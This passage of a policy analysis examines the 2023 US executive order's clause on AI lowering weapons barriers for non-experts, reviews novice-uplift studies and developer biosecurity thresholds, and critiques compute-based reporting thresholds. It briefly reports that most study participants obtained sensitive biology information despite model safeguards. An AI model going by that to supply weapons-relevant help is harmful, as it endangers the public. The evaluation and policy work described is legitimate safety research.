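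The definition does not require that anyone intend or cause harm. A model could meet it even if its developer built it for medical research, sold it only to hospitals and never heard of any misuse. Singh, in his essay for Lenhart and colleagues, describes this as a shift from regulating what AI does to governing what it can do. He compares it with older controls on fissile material and dangerous pathogens, which also apply before anyone has misused them, but notes that model weights are far easier to copy and far harder to track than uranium.

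### "Non-state actors" in the reporting section

Part of Section 4.2(a)(i)(C) was temporary. Until NIST had written guidance on red-team testing, companies had to report the results of any such tests they had conducted on a few subjects, including whether a model made it easier for "non-state actors" to develop, acquire and use biological weapons. The passage did not require companies to run these tests.

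The limit to biology fits the emphasis elsewhere in the order. Section 4.4, which covers CBRN threats in general, calls for "a particular focus on biological weapons". Bill Drexel of CNAS wrote at the time that industry and government leaders saw biosecurity as perhaps the first area where AI could greatly change the risk of a major catastrophe. He cited Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had told a Senate hearing in July 2023 that AI might dramatically accelerate bioweapons work within two to three years. However, a model could meet the definition because it helped with chemical weapons, and the stopgap did not mention the company's tests for chemical weapons risks.

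The order defines neither "non-expert", which refers to a person's knowledge, nor "non-state actor", which refers to whether the person works for a state. The two groups overlap, but neither contains the other.

| Person | A non-expert? | A non-state actor? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An amateur acting alone | Yes | Yes |
| A trained scientist in a terrorist group | No | Yes |
| An untrained officer in a state's secret service | Yes | No |
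| A scientist in a state weapons programme | No | No |

The second row matters most in practice. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had trained chemists among its members. A model that helped only such people would fall outside the weapons clause, although tests of similar help with biological weapons would have belonged in the interim reports. The last row concerns states and their experts, a case that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had raised and that neither phrase covers.

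Some people and groups are hard to place in the table. A government scientist who steals material and acts on a private grudge is employed by a state but isn't acting for it, so "non-state actor" is probably the better description. A militia that a government arms and directs is harder to classify, because the answer depends on how closely the government directs it.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how much depends on these choices. Suppose testers give novices and experts a harmless task that stands in for part of a weapons project. With books and a search engine, 1% of novices and 30% of experts succeed. When they also have an AI model, 3% of novices and 60% of experts succeed.

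| | Novices | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success without the model | 1% | 30% |
| Success with the model | 3% | 60% |
| Relative gain | Three times as likely | Twice as likely |
| Absolute gain | 2 percentage points | 30 percentage points |
| Extra successes per 1,000 people | 20 | 300 |

The novices gain more in relative terms but very little in absolute terms. An official could reasonably call a tripled success rate substantial. The developer could answer that 97 novices in 100 still fail, compared with 99 before, and that nobody would describe this as removing a barrier. Both would be using "substantially" in a normal way.

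Which group gains more also depends on the relative measure used. Statisticians often compare odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The novices' odds rise from 1:99 to 3:97, a factor of about 3.1. The experts' odds rise from 30:70 to 60:40, a factor of 3.5, so the experts gain more by this measure.

The experts' column is irrelevant under the weapons clause, although each expert gains 15 times as much as each novice in absolute terms. The clause therefore covers most of the extra successes only if more than 15 novices attempt the task for every expert who does. A test about non-state actors would need to count both novices and experts outside government, and the total would depend mostly on how many trained people such groups can recruit.

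The baseline can change the answer just as easily, even if the success rate with the new model stays at 3%. If novices using last year's model already succeed 2.5% of the time, the new model adds half a percentage point. If the comparison is with novices who have no resources, and only one in a thousand succeeds, the new model makes success thirty times as likely.

Small effects on novices also take large trials to detect. By the usual statistical conventions (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real effect), a trial would need roughly 770 people in each group to distinguish a rate of 1% from 3%, but only about 40 to distinguish 30% from 60%. The clause therefore depends on novices, the group in which a change can be hardest to detect. The few studies available by early 2024 found no statistically significant benefit, but they were small and did not rule out an increase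 from 1% to 3%.

### The argument over open wording

The best argument for leaving terms such as "substantially" open is that precise terms go out of date. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS made this argument about the order's general principles. He said that rules tied to technical standards and thresholds risk falling behind AI, though he accepted that principles are more ambiguous. Two commenters from the Institute for Law & AI likewise wrote, in the institute's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), that numerical thresholds are "particularly at risk of becoming obsolete".

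*Legal Considerations* gives the example of US export controls in the 1990s and early 2000s, which defined a "supercomputer" by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the threshold, so the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the unit became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. A clause about helping non-experts to make weapons will not become outdated in that way. For much the same reason, the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, has since urged Congress to have CAISI develop "a dynamic definition based on capabilities".

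The consequences of meeting the definition were also modest. A company that wrongly treated its model as covered would have filed unnecessary reports but could still have released the model. That makes a vague boundary easier to defend, although Singh notes that industry commenters objected to the amount and sensitivity of the technical information they would have to disclose.

However, a developer needs to know whether the rules will apply to a model before it spends a large sum on training. Anderljung and colleagues thought a regulatory definition should let people determine this "ex ante", before anyone builds the model. The weapons clause cannot do this, because testers can measure help to novices only in a finished model. According to *Legal Considerations*, when the scope of a rule is uncertain, some companies do too much out of caution, while others do too little without realising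 it. When NIST drafted guidance for dual-use foundation models, the research group GovAI asked the agency to specify what counted as one.

Anderljung and colleagues also wrote that a good legal definition should have certain qualities, including being precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. The weapons clause is understandable, because a person with no technical training can see what it is about, and flexible, because it can cover new kinds of model. But it is neither precise nor easy to apply. As a partial remedy, Anderljung and colleagues suggested letting an expert regulator maintain a list of dangerous capabilities and revise it as knowledge improves. They also warned that the regulator might keep lengthening the list until it overburdened developers.

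Uncertain evidence makes the problem worse. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several major developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices to develop weapons. Section 3(k) requires more than this, since it applies to a model that "exhibits" a dangerous capability or could easily be made to. The drafters did not say who had to prove what. While the only consequence was a report, a cautious company could settle the doubt by reporting. If a legislature attached a fine or a ban on release to the same words, the company would need to know whether a rise from 1% to 3% was substantial, which it could not tell from the clause.

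## What studies of novices show about the weapons clause

Nobody has publicly shown that an AI model meets the weapons clause on its stricter readings, though models from 2025 arguably met the loosest one. Novices with a model have done far better than novices without one on written and computer-based tasks, but they were no more likely to finish in the largest laboratory trial. The four main studies all concern biology, so they provide little evidence about chemical weapons and none about nuclear or radiological ones.

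### Two planning studies from January 2024

Two studies appeared three months after Biden signed the order. One of them, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest 2024), reported a RAND exercise in which small teams played attackers. According to Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, RAND recruited 15 groups of three people and asked each group to plan one of four harmful outcomes. Every group could use the internet. For each outcome, one group also had a chatbot and another had a different one.

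RAND concluded that the models then available "did not measurably change the risk" of such an attack. Walsh quotes a stronger version of the conclusion, that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor. He thought this might overstate the result, because the teams had only written plans. The small sample is also a reason for caution, since with two chatbot teams for each outcome, one unusually able team could hide a real effect or create a false one.

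The other study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), measured *uplift*, meaning how much better a person does at a harmful task with an AI model than with only the other resources available to them. It compared biology experts and students, with and without GPT-4, the company's best model at the time. GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, which OpenAI said was not large enough to be conclusive. Only the students' results bear directly on the clause, because it concerns non-experts.

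### Novices in a laboratory

Neither study tested whether participants could carry out their plans. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran such a test in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 adults, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences.

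An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without the usual filters for dangerous questions. The researchers blocked the other group from using AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines. The trial therefore had a fixed baseline, which the clause lacks.

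Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, attempting five tasks that together stand in for producing a virus in a laboratory. They received safety training and a short course on using AI models, but no laboratory instructions. The staff who judged their work did not know which group each participant was in. Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure as the number of participants who completed the three core tasks.

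| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only | P-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Completed the cell culture task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

A P-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large in the AI group's favour if AI made no difference. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and only the last row meets that threshold. That result deserves less weight than the others because it excludes people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, and is one of several secondary comparisons.

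Other measures also favoured the AI group slightly. Its members finished the cell culture task about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the results, the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have lowered the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it, though a benefit was more likely.

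The range is so wide because few people completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to do so. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Under the conventions in the worked example above, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as took part.

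Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI users came to think the models had helped them less, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

The trial left out some obstacles that a real attacker would face. Active Site supplied a working laboratory and the materials, so the results do not show whether a model would help someone "acquire" a weapon. The trial also simplified some tasks and did not require participants to combine them into one project. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the trial's two funders. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

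### Novices at a computer

A study by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio had a very different result in the same month. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology questions and computing tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten novices with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between problems with AI and problems without it. The other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program, and each typically did one task, with or without AI.

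Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were on average 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a 95% range from 2.63 to 6.87. This average is probably a ratio of odds, which can be much larger than the change in raw scores, because the largest gain they describe on any one question set was about fourfold. Four of the question sets also had scores from experts working without AI, and novices with AI outscored them on three. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

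The result is less certain than the range suggests. All the written answers came from ten people, who knew when they were using AI and so may have tried harder or expected to do better. A few participants also found some of the questions posted online. Neither problem is likely to explain a gap this large, particularly as the researchers stopped collecting data early for one of the two affected sets.

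The models alone often scored higher than novices using them. The novices evidently ignored good answers or failed to ask for them. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

### What developers have concluded

Developers have to decide on safeguards before such studies are complete. Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would meaningfully help novices. According to Zhang and colleagues, one factor was internal trials in which the model gave notable uplift on acquiring biological weapons. They note that some earlier uplift studies had only eight to ten participants.

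In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some successors to its o3 model to reach the "High" level in biology. A month later, the company treated ChatGPT Agent as "High" as a precaution. OpenAI explained in a post about biology that it did not think it acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before choosing its safeguards.

By late 2026, this precaution had become routine. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers helping people with basic technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 covers helping well-resourced teams develop new ones. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a published account of how it tested the model, Anthropic wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model passed CB-1. The company had been similarly unsure about earlier models and had "conservatively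 treated" them as having the capability.

The evidence in the card was mixed. Mythos 5.1 passed Anthropic's threshold for notable capability on two long virology tasks. On a virology test that includes images, it scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.221. Anthropic also asked experts to try to develop catastrophic scenarios using a version of the model with its safeguards removed, and to rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, defined as saving an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. A group of Anthropic's science fellows produced plans that reviewers rated only marginally feasible.

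By contrast, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, provided "limited" uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons.

The question about novices remains unsettled, even with the newest models. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Under section 3(k), both would have had the same status despite their different safeguards.

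In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the new model did not reach CB-2, but complained that readers could not tell what result would have changed the decision. In one exercise on bacterial viruses, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Anthropic had not said publicly how many such answers would be too many.

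OpenAI also has two levels in biology, "High" and the more serious "Critical", which its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers in separate sections. Both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, received a "High" rating for biological and chemical capability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). An outside assessment, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), found Astra "highly capable" in biology, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump.

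Much of the newer testing concerns skilled scientific work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one OpenAI test in which the model predicts which hypotheses an unpublished experiment will support, and another in which it develops new methods for computational biology. Neither test involves novices. Anthropic has acknowledged that once it has safeguards for a threshold, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed it. That makes sense for a company deciding how to protect a product, but it would leave an official who had to apply the weapons clause with less evidence.

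### The companies' thresholds and the clause

The companies' lower thresholds resemble the weapons clause closely enough to invite comparison.

| | Weapons clause | Anthropic's CB-1 | OpenAI's "High" in biology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who receives help | Non-experts | People or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Novices |
| How much help | "Substantially lowering the barrier" | "Significantly help" | Meaningful help |
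| With which activities | Design, synthesize, acquire or use | Create or obtain, and deploy | Create |
| Which weapons | CBRN | Chemical or biological | Known biological threats |
| Scale of harm | Not stated in the clause | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | Not stated here |

CB-1 is harder to meet than the weapons clause in most respects. The model must help with deploying the weapon as well as making or obtaining it, and the weapon must be capable of catastrophic damage. A model that definitely met CB-1 would almost certainly satisfy the clause, but one that only helped novices design a crude chemical device might satisfy the clause and fall far short of CB-1.

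Anthropic treats a model as CB-1 when it is unsure whether the model qualifies, so its decisions do not prove that its models met the clause. The companies' wording is also vague, since "significantly" and "meaningful" are no easier to measure than the order's "substantially". The companies can use such terms because they choose their own safeguards and can apply them when in doubt.

### Why the results differ

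The two 2026 studies tested largely the same generation of models with people who had little biological training, so the choice of task probably explains much of the difference in their results. Laboratory work requires correct answers, as written questions do, but it also requires steady hands, clean technique and the judgement to notice that something has gone wrong. People often learn these skills by watching someone else, which may be why participants valued YouTube so highly.

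Even on questions of knowledge, a model that scores high on a test may not give novices useful advice. By 2025, the best model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of practical troubleshooting. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write such tests in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. Anthropic's testers noticed the same problem with Mythos 5.1 a year later. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward.

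The studies also scored participants differently. A participant in Zhang and colleagues' study could improve by getting a few more questions right. Hong and colleagues' main measure gave no credit to someone who completed two of the three core tasks. On their more gradual measure, progress through the steps, AI users were ahead in nearly all cases. The two studies therefore conflict less than the results "4.16 times" and "no significant difference" suggest.

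Newer models could change either result. Developers have replaced the mid-2025 models several times, and later ones can do more work without step-by-step direction. But the 2025 models beat experts on written tests without increasing the number of novices who finished the laboratory work, so higher test scores alone would not show that the laboratory result is out of date. Better tools and more practised users might matter as much. Hong and colleagues warn against using their trial to estimate the worst case, or what novices could do with software that automates laboratory work.

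Averages may also be the wrong measure of danger, because AI could help one capable person do great harm even if it did nothing for most people. Use of the models in the laboratory trial ranged from almost none to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Heavier use did not predict success in cell culture, but the trial was too small to reveal much about rare, exceptionally able participants. Five of the nine people who finished the core tasks had no AI.

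The Mythos 5.1 system card describes an exercise with more skilled users. Five biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in AI models on a plan to protect a crop from disease. The graders could not reliably tell the general microbiologists' plans from those of the plant disease specialists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. If expertise has to relate to the particular task, the generalists who received this help would count as "non-experts" despite their doctorates in biology.

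The burden of proof also matters. The same laboratory trial found no significant increase in the number of novices who finished with AI, but its results also suggest that AI may have doubled a novice's chances. A developer worried about releasing a dangerous model would focus on the possible doubling, but an official who had to show that a model "exhibits" the capability could not rely on it.

### Which readings of "substantially" the results satisfy

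Each result supports some readings of the word and not others.

| Reading of "substantially" | Results that support it | Results that do not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novices produce much better answers or plans | Zhang and colleagues: 4.16 times as accurate | Mouton and colleagues: no measurable change; OpenAI, 2024: mild and inconclusive |
| Novices work faster or get further | Hong and colleagues: one task about six days sooner, ahead at 21 of 22 steps | Hong and colleagues: no significant time saving on the other tasks |
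| More novices complete the practical work | None | Hong and colleagues: 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |
| At least three times as many novices complete it | None | Hong and colleagues: the 95% range ends at 2.62 |

The first reading is the easiest to satisfy. It takes the clause's "or" literally, so helping to "design" a weapon is enough. Even then, good answers to biology questions are only indirect evidence of a good weapon design.

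The second reading fits a clause about "lowering" a barrier, because a person who gets further before failing has faced a lower barrier. Saving six days on one task in eight weeks would be weak evidence that the barrier was "substantially" lowered. The third reading is closest to what most people would fear, but no result here supports it. The laboratory trial is evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but it does not rule out an effect that many officials would call substantial.

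In the most definite statement from a developer, Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It was less definite about novices, for whom it only treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities. Three months later, the company disclosed that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The weapons clause does not cover help to trained scientists in their own field, however large that help is.

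## The computing threshold that stood in for the definition

A company could not tell from the weapons clause whether a planned model would count as a dual-use foundation model, so for reporting purposes Biden substituted a computing threshold that the company could check in advance. Section 4.2(b) required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions that made a model reportable, and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. For models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a thousand times lower.

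An operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication or an addition. The threshold is the total number of operations used in training, not the speed at which they are performed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a figure of about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations per week for an Nvidia A100, a common training chip in 2023. At that rate, a single A100 would need roughly 10,000 years to reach 10<sup>26</sup>.

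The order did use speed for a separate duty to report large computing clusters, which applied at a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. A cluster running at that rate would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in under 12 days, though real training uses only part of the theoretical speed. The order used 10<sup>26</sup> again in section 4.2(c), on foreign customers of American cloud companies, as a provisional sign that a model could help with malicious cyber activity. Neither passage gives a reason for choosing that number.

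### Estimating a training run

Developers usually estimate training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the total number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (word fragments, or single DNA letters in some biological models) that the model processes in training. To make a prediction, the software multiplies each parameter by a value and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter for each token. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, calls this the standard approximation. The approximation leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, such as the extra work of handling very long texts.

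The factor of six depends on counting a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. BIS adopted that convention in the rule it proposed in the Federal Register in September 2024. If it had counted the pair as one operation, every estimate would have been halved, and a training run estimated at 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have fallen below the threshold.

The formula gives these results for a general language model from Meta and a biological model from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and its partners:

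- Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × (405 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15.6 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>
- Evo 2: 6 × (40.3 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (9.3 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, using 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or 38% of the order's general threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to cross that threshold with a model of the same size. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report 2.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations for their model, about 22 times the biological threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> and about 2% of the general one. Evo 2's developers never had to report it under the order because it appeared after Trump had revoked the order.

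A small difference in parameter count can decide whether a model near the threshold exceeds it, as with the smaller version of Evo 2. Its developers call it a 7-billion-parameter model and trained it on 2.4 trillion tokens, which gives 1.01 × 10<sup>23</sup>, just over the threshold. Their table of specifications lists 6.5 billion parameters, which gives 9.4 × 10<sup>22</sup>, just under it.

*UberWeb* explains that for a mixture-of-experts model, N is the number of parameters active for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, so its training compute comes to about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Using the total parameter count would give 6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, 18 times as much. The size floor in section 3(k) most naturally refers to total parameters, so a mixture-of-experts model can be far above that floor while its training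 compute is well below the threshold.

D is the total number of tokens the model processes, including repeats. Brixi and colleagues list the protein model ESM3 with 98 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, which would give 4.5 × 10<sup>23</sup>. However, they put its training compute at 1.07 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The likely explanation is that 771 billion is the number of distinct tokens and that the model processed many of them more than once.

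### Where the threshold and the definition disagreed

Evo 2 would have been reportable without meeting the definition in section 3(k). It has enough parameters, and its developers trained it on genomes from all domains of life, but like the invented protein model discussed earlier, it is probably too narrow to meet the criteria on broad data and a wide range of contexts.

The order is better read as extending the reporting duty to some models outside its own definition. The definition requires broad training data, which a model trained primarily on biological sequences will rarely have. Such a model could be read as exempt, because section 4.2(a) covers information about "dual-use foundation models" and section 4.2(b) only specifies which of them to report, but then the biological threshold would have had almost no effect. BIS did not have to settle this in its proposed rule, because it kept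 the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold and left biological models to a separate survey.

The lower threshold also addressed a different danger from the weapons clause, which concerns non-experts. In its comments on the order, SecureBio warned that specialised biological tools could raise the "ceiling" of harm and make biological weapons more useful to skilled people. Non-experts would struggle to use such tools at all.

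The opposite mismatch, in which a general model had all the capabilities in section 3(k) but fell below 10<sup>26</sup> operations, was more serious. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, took 2.1 million H100 chip-hours to train. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision operations per second, so the training run cannot have used much more than 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, even if every chip had always worked at full speed. Even if OpenAI's worst-case test had shown the model to be highly dangerous, the interim threshold would not have required a report.

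Another gap involved models trained on mixed data. *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, gives the example of Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter language model for science. Its developers used more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and included large biological databases, but most of the training data was not biological, so the lower threshold probably did not apply. Epoch AI calculated that a developer could train a general model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations on all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences, and they would still be a minority of the data. The developer would not have to report that model under either threshold, even though it used a hundred times as many operations as the biological threshold.

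### Why count operations at all?

Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, made the fullest case for compute thresholds. Developers already estimate compute before training starts because large runs are expensive, so the government can learn about a model early enough to ask how the company will protect the weights during training.

Outsiders can also check the figure without seeing the model. Epoch AI estimates that xTrimoPGLM-100B, a Chinese protein model, took about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train. Its developers used 768 A100 chips between 18 January and 30 June 2023, which could have performed at most 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in that time. The estimate therefore implies that the chips ran at about 18% of their theoretical speed, which is plausible. A cloud company could do a similar check from its own records.

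A high threshold also spares small companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations costs about $70 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments. In September 2024, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology firms. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise states that only a few companies can carry out such runs, and only once or twice a year.

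Exceeding the threshold does not show that a model is dangerous. Compute correlates with how well a model predicts its training data, which correlates with what the model can do, which correlates with risk. Each correlation is loose, and Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They recommend using it only as an initial filter, followed by capability tests to decide what precautions a company must take. They compare a compute threshold to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires a platform with 45 million monthly users to assess its risks, although having many users does not prove that a platform is harmful.

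The 2023 order fitted this advice fairly well, because crossing the line led only to reports.

### Better algorithms, distillation and thinking for longer

*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls 10<sup>26</sup> an arbitrary number and notes that most well-known commercial developers do not publish their training compute. This secrecy is a problem for researchers, but much less of a problem for a government that can require developers to report the figure. The charge of arbitrariness is harder to answer, because models do not change in any particular way at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Defenders can say at most that any filter needs a cutoff.

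A more damaging objection is that the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. If better methods cut it to a third each year, an ability that first appeared at 10<sup>26</sup> would need less than 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> three years later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly.

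Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had raised relevant challenges but misjudged the thresholds' purpose. They expected the relationship to weaken gradually, which would leave time to adjust the number, and section 4.2(b) called for regular updates. It is not obvious whether to raise or lower it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while cheaper chips are a reason to raise it, since otherwise the rules would cover ever smaller companies. Evidence that models above the threshold are harmless would be another reason to raise it.

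Distillation is a faster route to the same result. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that distillation separates a deployed model's capabilities from the compute used in the original training run. The order did not say whether the larger, original model's compute counts towards the smaller, distilled model's total. An explanatory recital in the EU's AI Act goes further by including compute used to generate synthetic training data.

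Fine-tuning raises a similar counting problem. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only the main training run, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the compute and outsiders do it constantly. BIS chose a broader definition of training that included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. That definition suits current practice better, because developers now use much more compute for reinforcement learning. However, the proposed rule applied to a company "conducting any AI model training run" above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If one company trained a base model with 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and another added 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the finished model would exceed the threshold, but arguably neither company would have conducted a reportable run.

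The third way around the threshold is to let a finished model reason for longer, or to have it produce many answers and keep the best, neither of which requires extra training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, illustrates this with an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> training operations if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10<sup>24</sup> if it does more computing at the time of use. The order, the EU's AI Act and Britain's emerging rules all base their thresholds on training compute and don't count computing done at the time of use. Ansari still considers training compute useful as a first screen, but not enough on its own.

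In 2024 Heim and Koessler doubted that improvements made after the main training run would let a model "leapfrog" others trained with orders of magnitude more compute. A year later, gpt-oss-120b performed nearly as well as o3 in biology with modest training compute. This is some evidence against their view, but OpenAI has not published o3's training compute for comparison.

Calling the threshold a first filter answers only part of the criticism. Later testing can clear a harmless model that crosses the threshold, with little burden on the developer beyond paperwork, but nobody asks for tests of a dangerous model that stays below it. The EU's AI Act reduced this risk by letting the European Commission classify a model below the Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users. Section 4.2(b) contained no such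 procedure for individual models, so the Secretary would have had to change the technical conditions.

A compute threshold is therefore much more likely to cover the model in which a dangerous ability first appears, probably one of the largest, than the cheaper models that later acquire it. This is a weakness for a clause about non-experts, since the cheaper models are the ones anybody can run.

### Doubts about the biological threshold

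The case for a compute threshold is weaker in biology. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a biological threshold made sense, because researchers knew little about how such models improve with scale and data quality matters more. Specialised biological tools also need about a hundredth of the compute of general models, so a threshold low enough to cover them would apply to many more organisations. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, estimate that a 10<sup>23</sup>-operation training run costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, which a well-funded university laboratory might afford.

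When Epoch AI examined the field in 2024, xTrimoPGLM-100B was well above the threshold and more than a dozen models were within a factor of ten of it. Compute for biological models had been growing eight- to tenfold a year, so the successors of those models could have crossed the threshold within about a year. xTrimoPGLM-100B came from Tsinghua University and BioMap Research, a company based in China. BIS's proposed rule covered only American companies and people or organisations in the United States, so it probably would not have covered the best example of a reportable biological model.

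By 2026 Epoch AI had compiled a database of 1,196 newer AI models in biology and concluded that data, rather than compute, appeared to be the main bottleneck, and that compute might matter even less for misuse. The developers of Evo 2, for example, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data. They found the model then did little better than chance at producing proteins from human viruses, though they warned that further training might undo this. Removing those genomes would not change a count of operations.

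### How many models are above the line

At first, the general threshold covered few if any models. BIS wrote in September 2024 that it exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Heim and Koessler think this was deliberate, because a model larger than any before it may have abilities that nobody has seen. They estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a successor to Llama 3.1 405B would cross 10<sup>26</sup> in about nine months.

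*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that by April 2025 two publicly available models had probably exceeded the order's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, compared with about 30 above 10<sup>25</sup>. The paper forecasts between 45 and 148 models above 10<sup>26</sup> by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. Epoch AI expects more than 200 by 2030 and warns that so many models could make the threshold difficult to operate. Both forecasts count models rather than companies, and one company may release several such models in a year. Still, the argument that the rule would affect only a handful of developers gets weaker each year that the threshold stays fixed.

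### The numbers in two later rules

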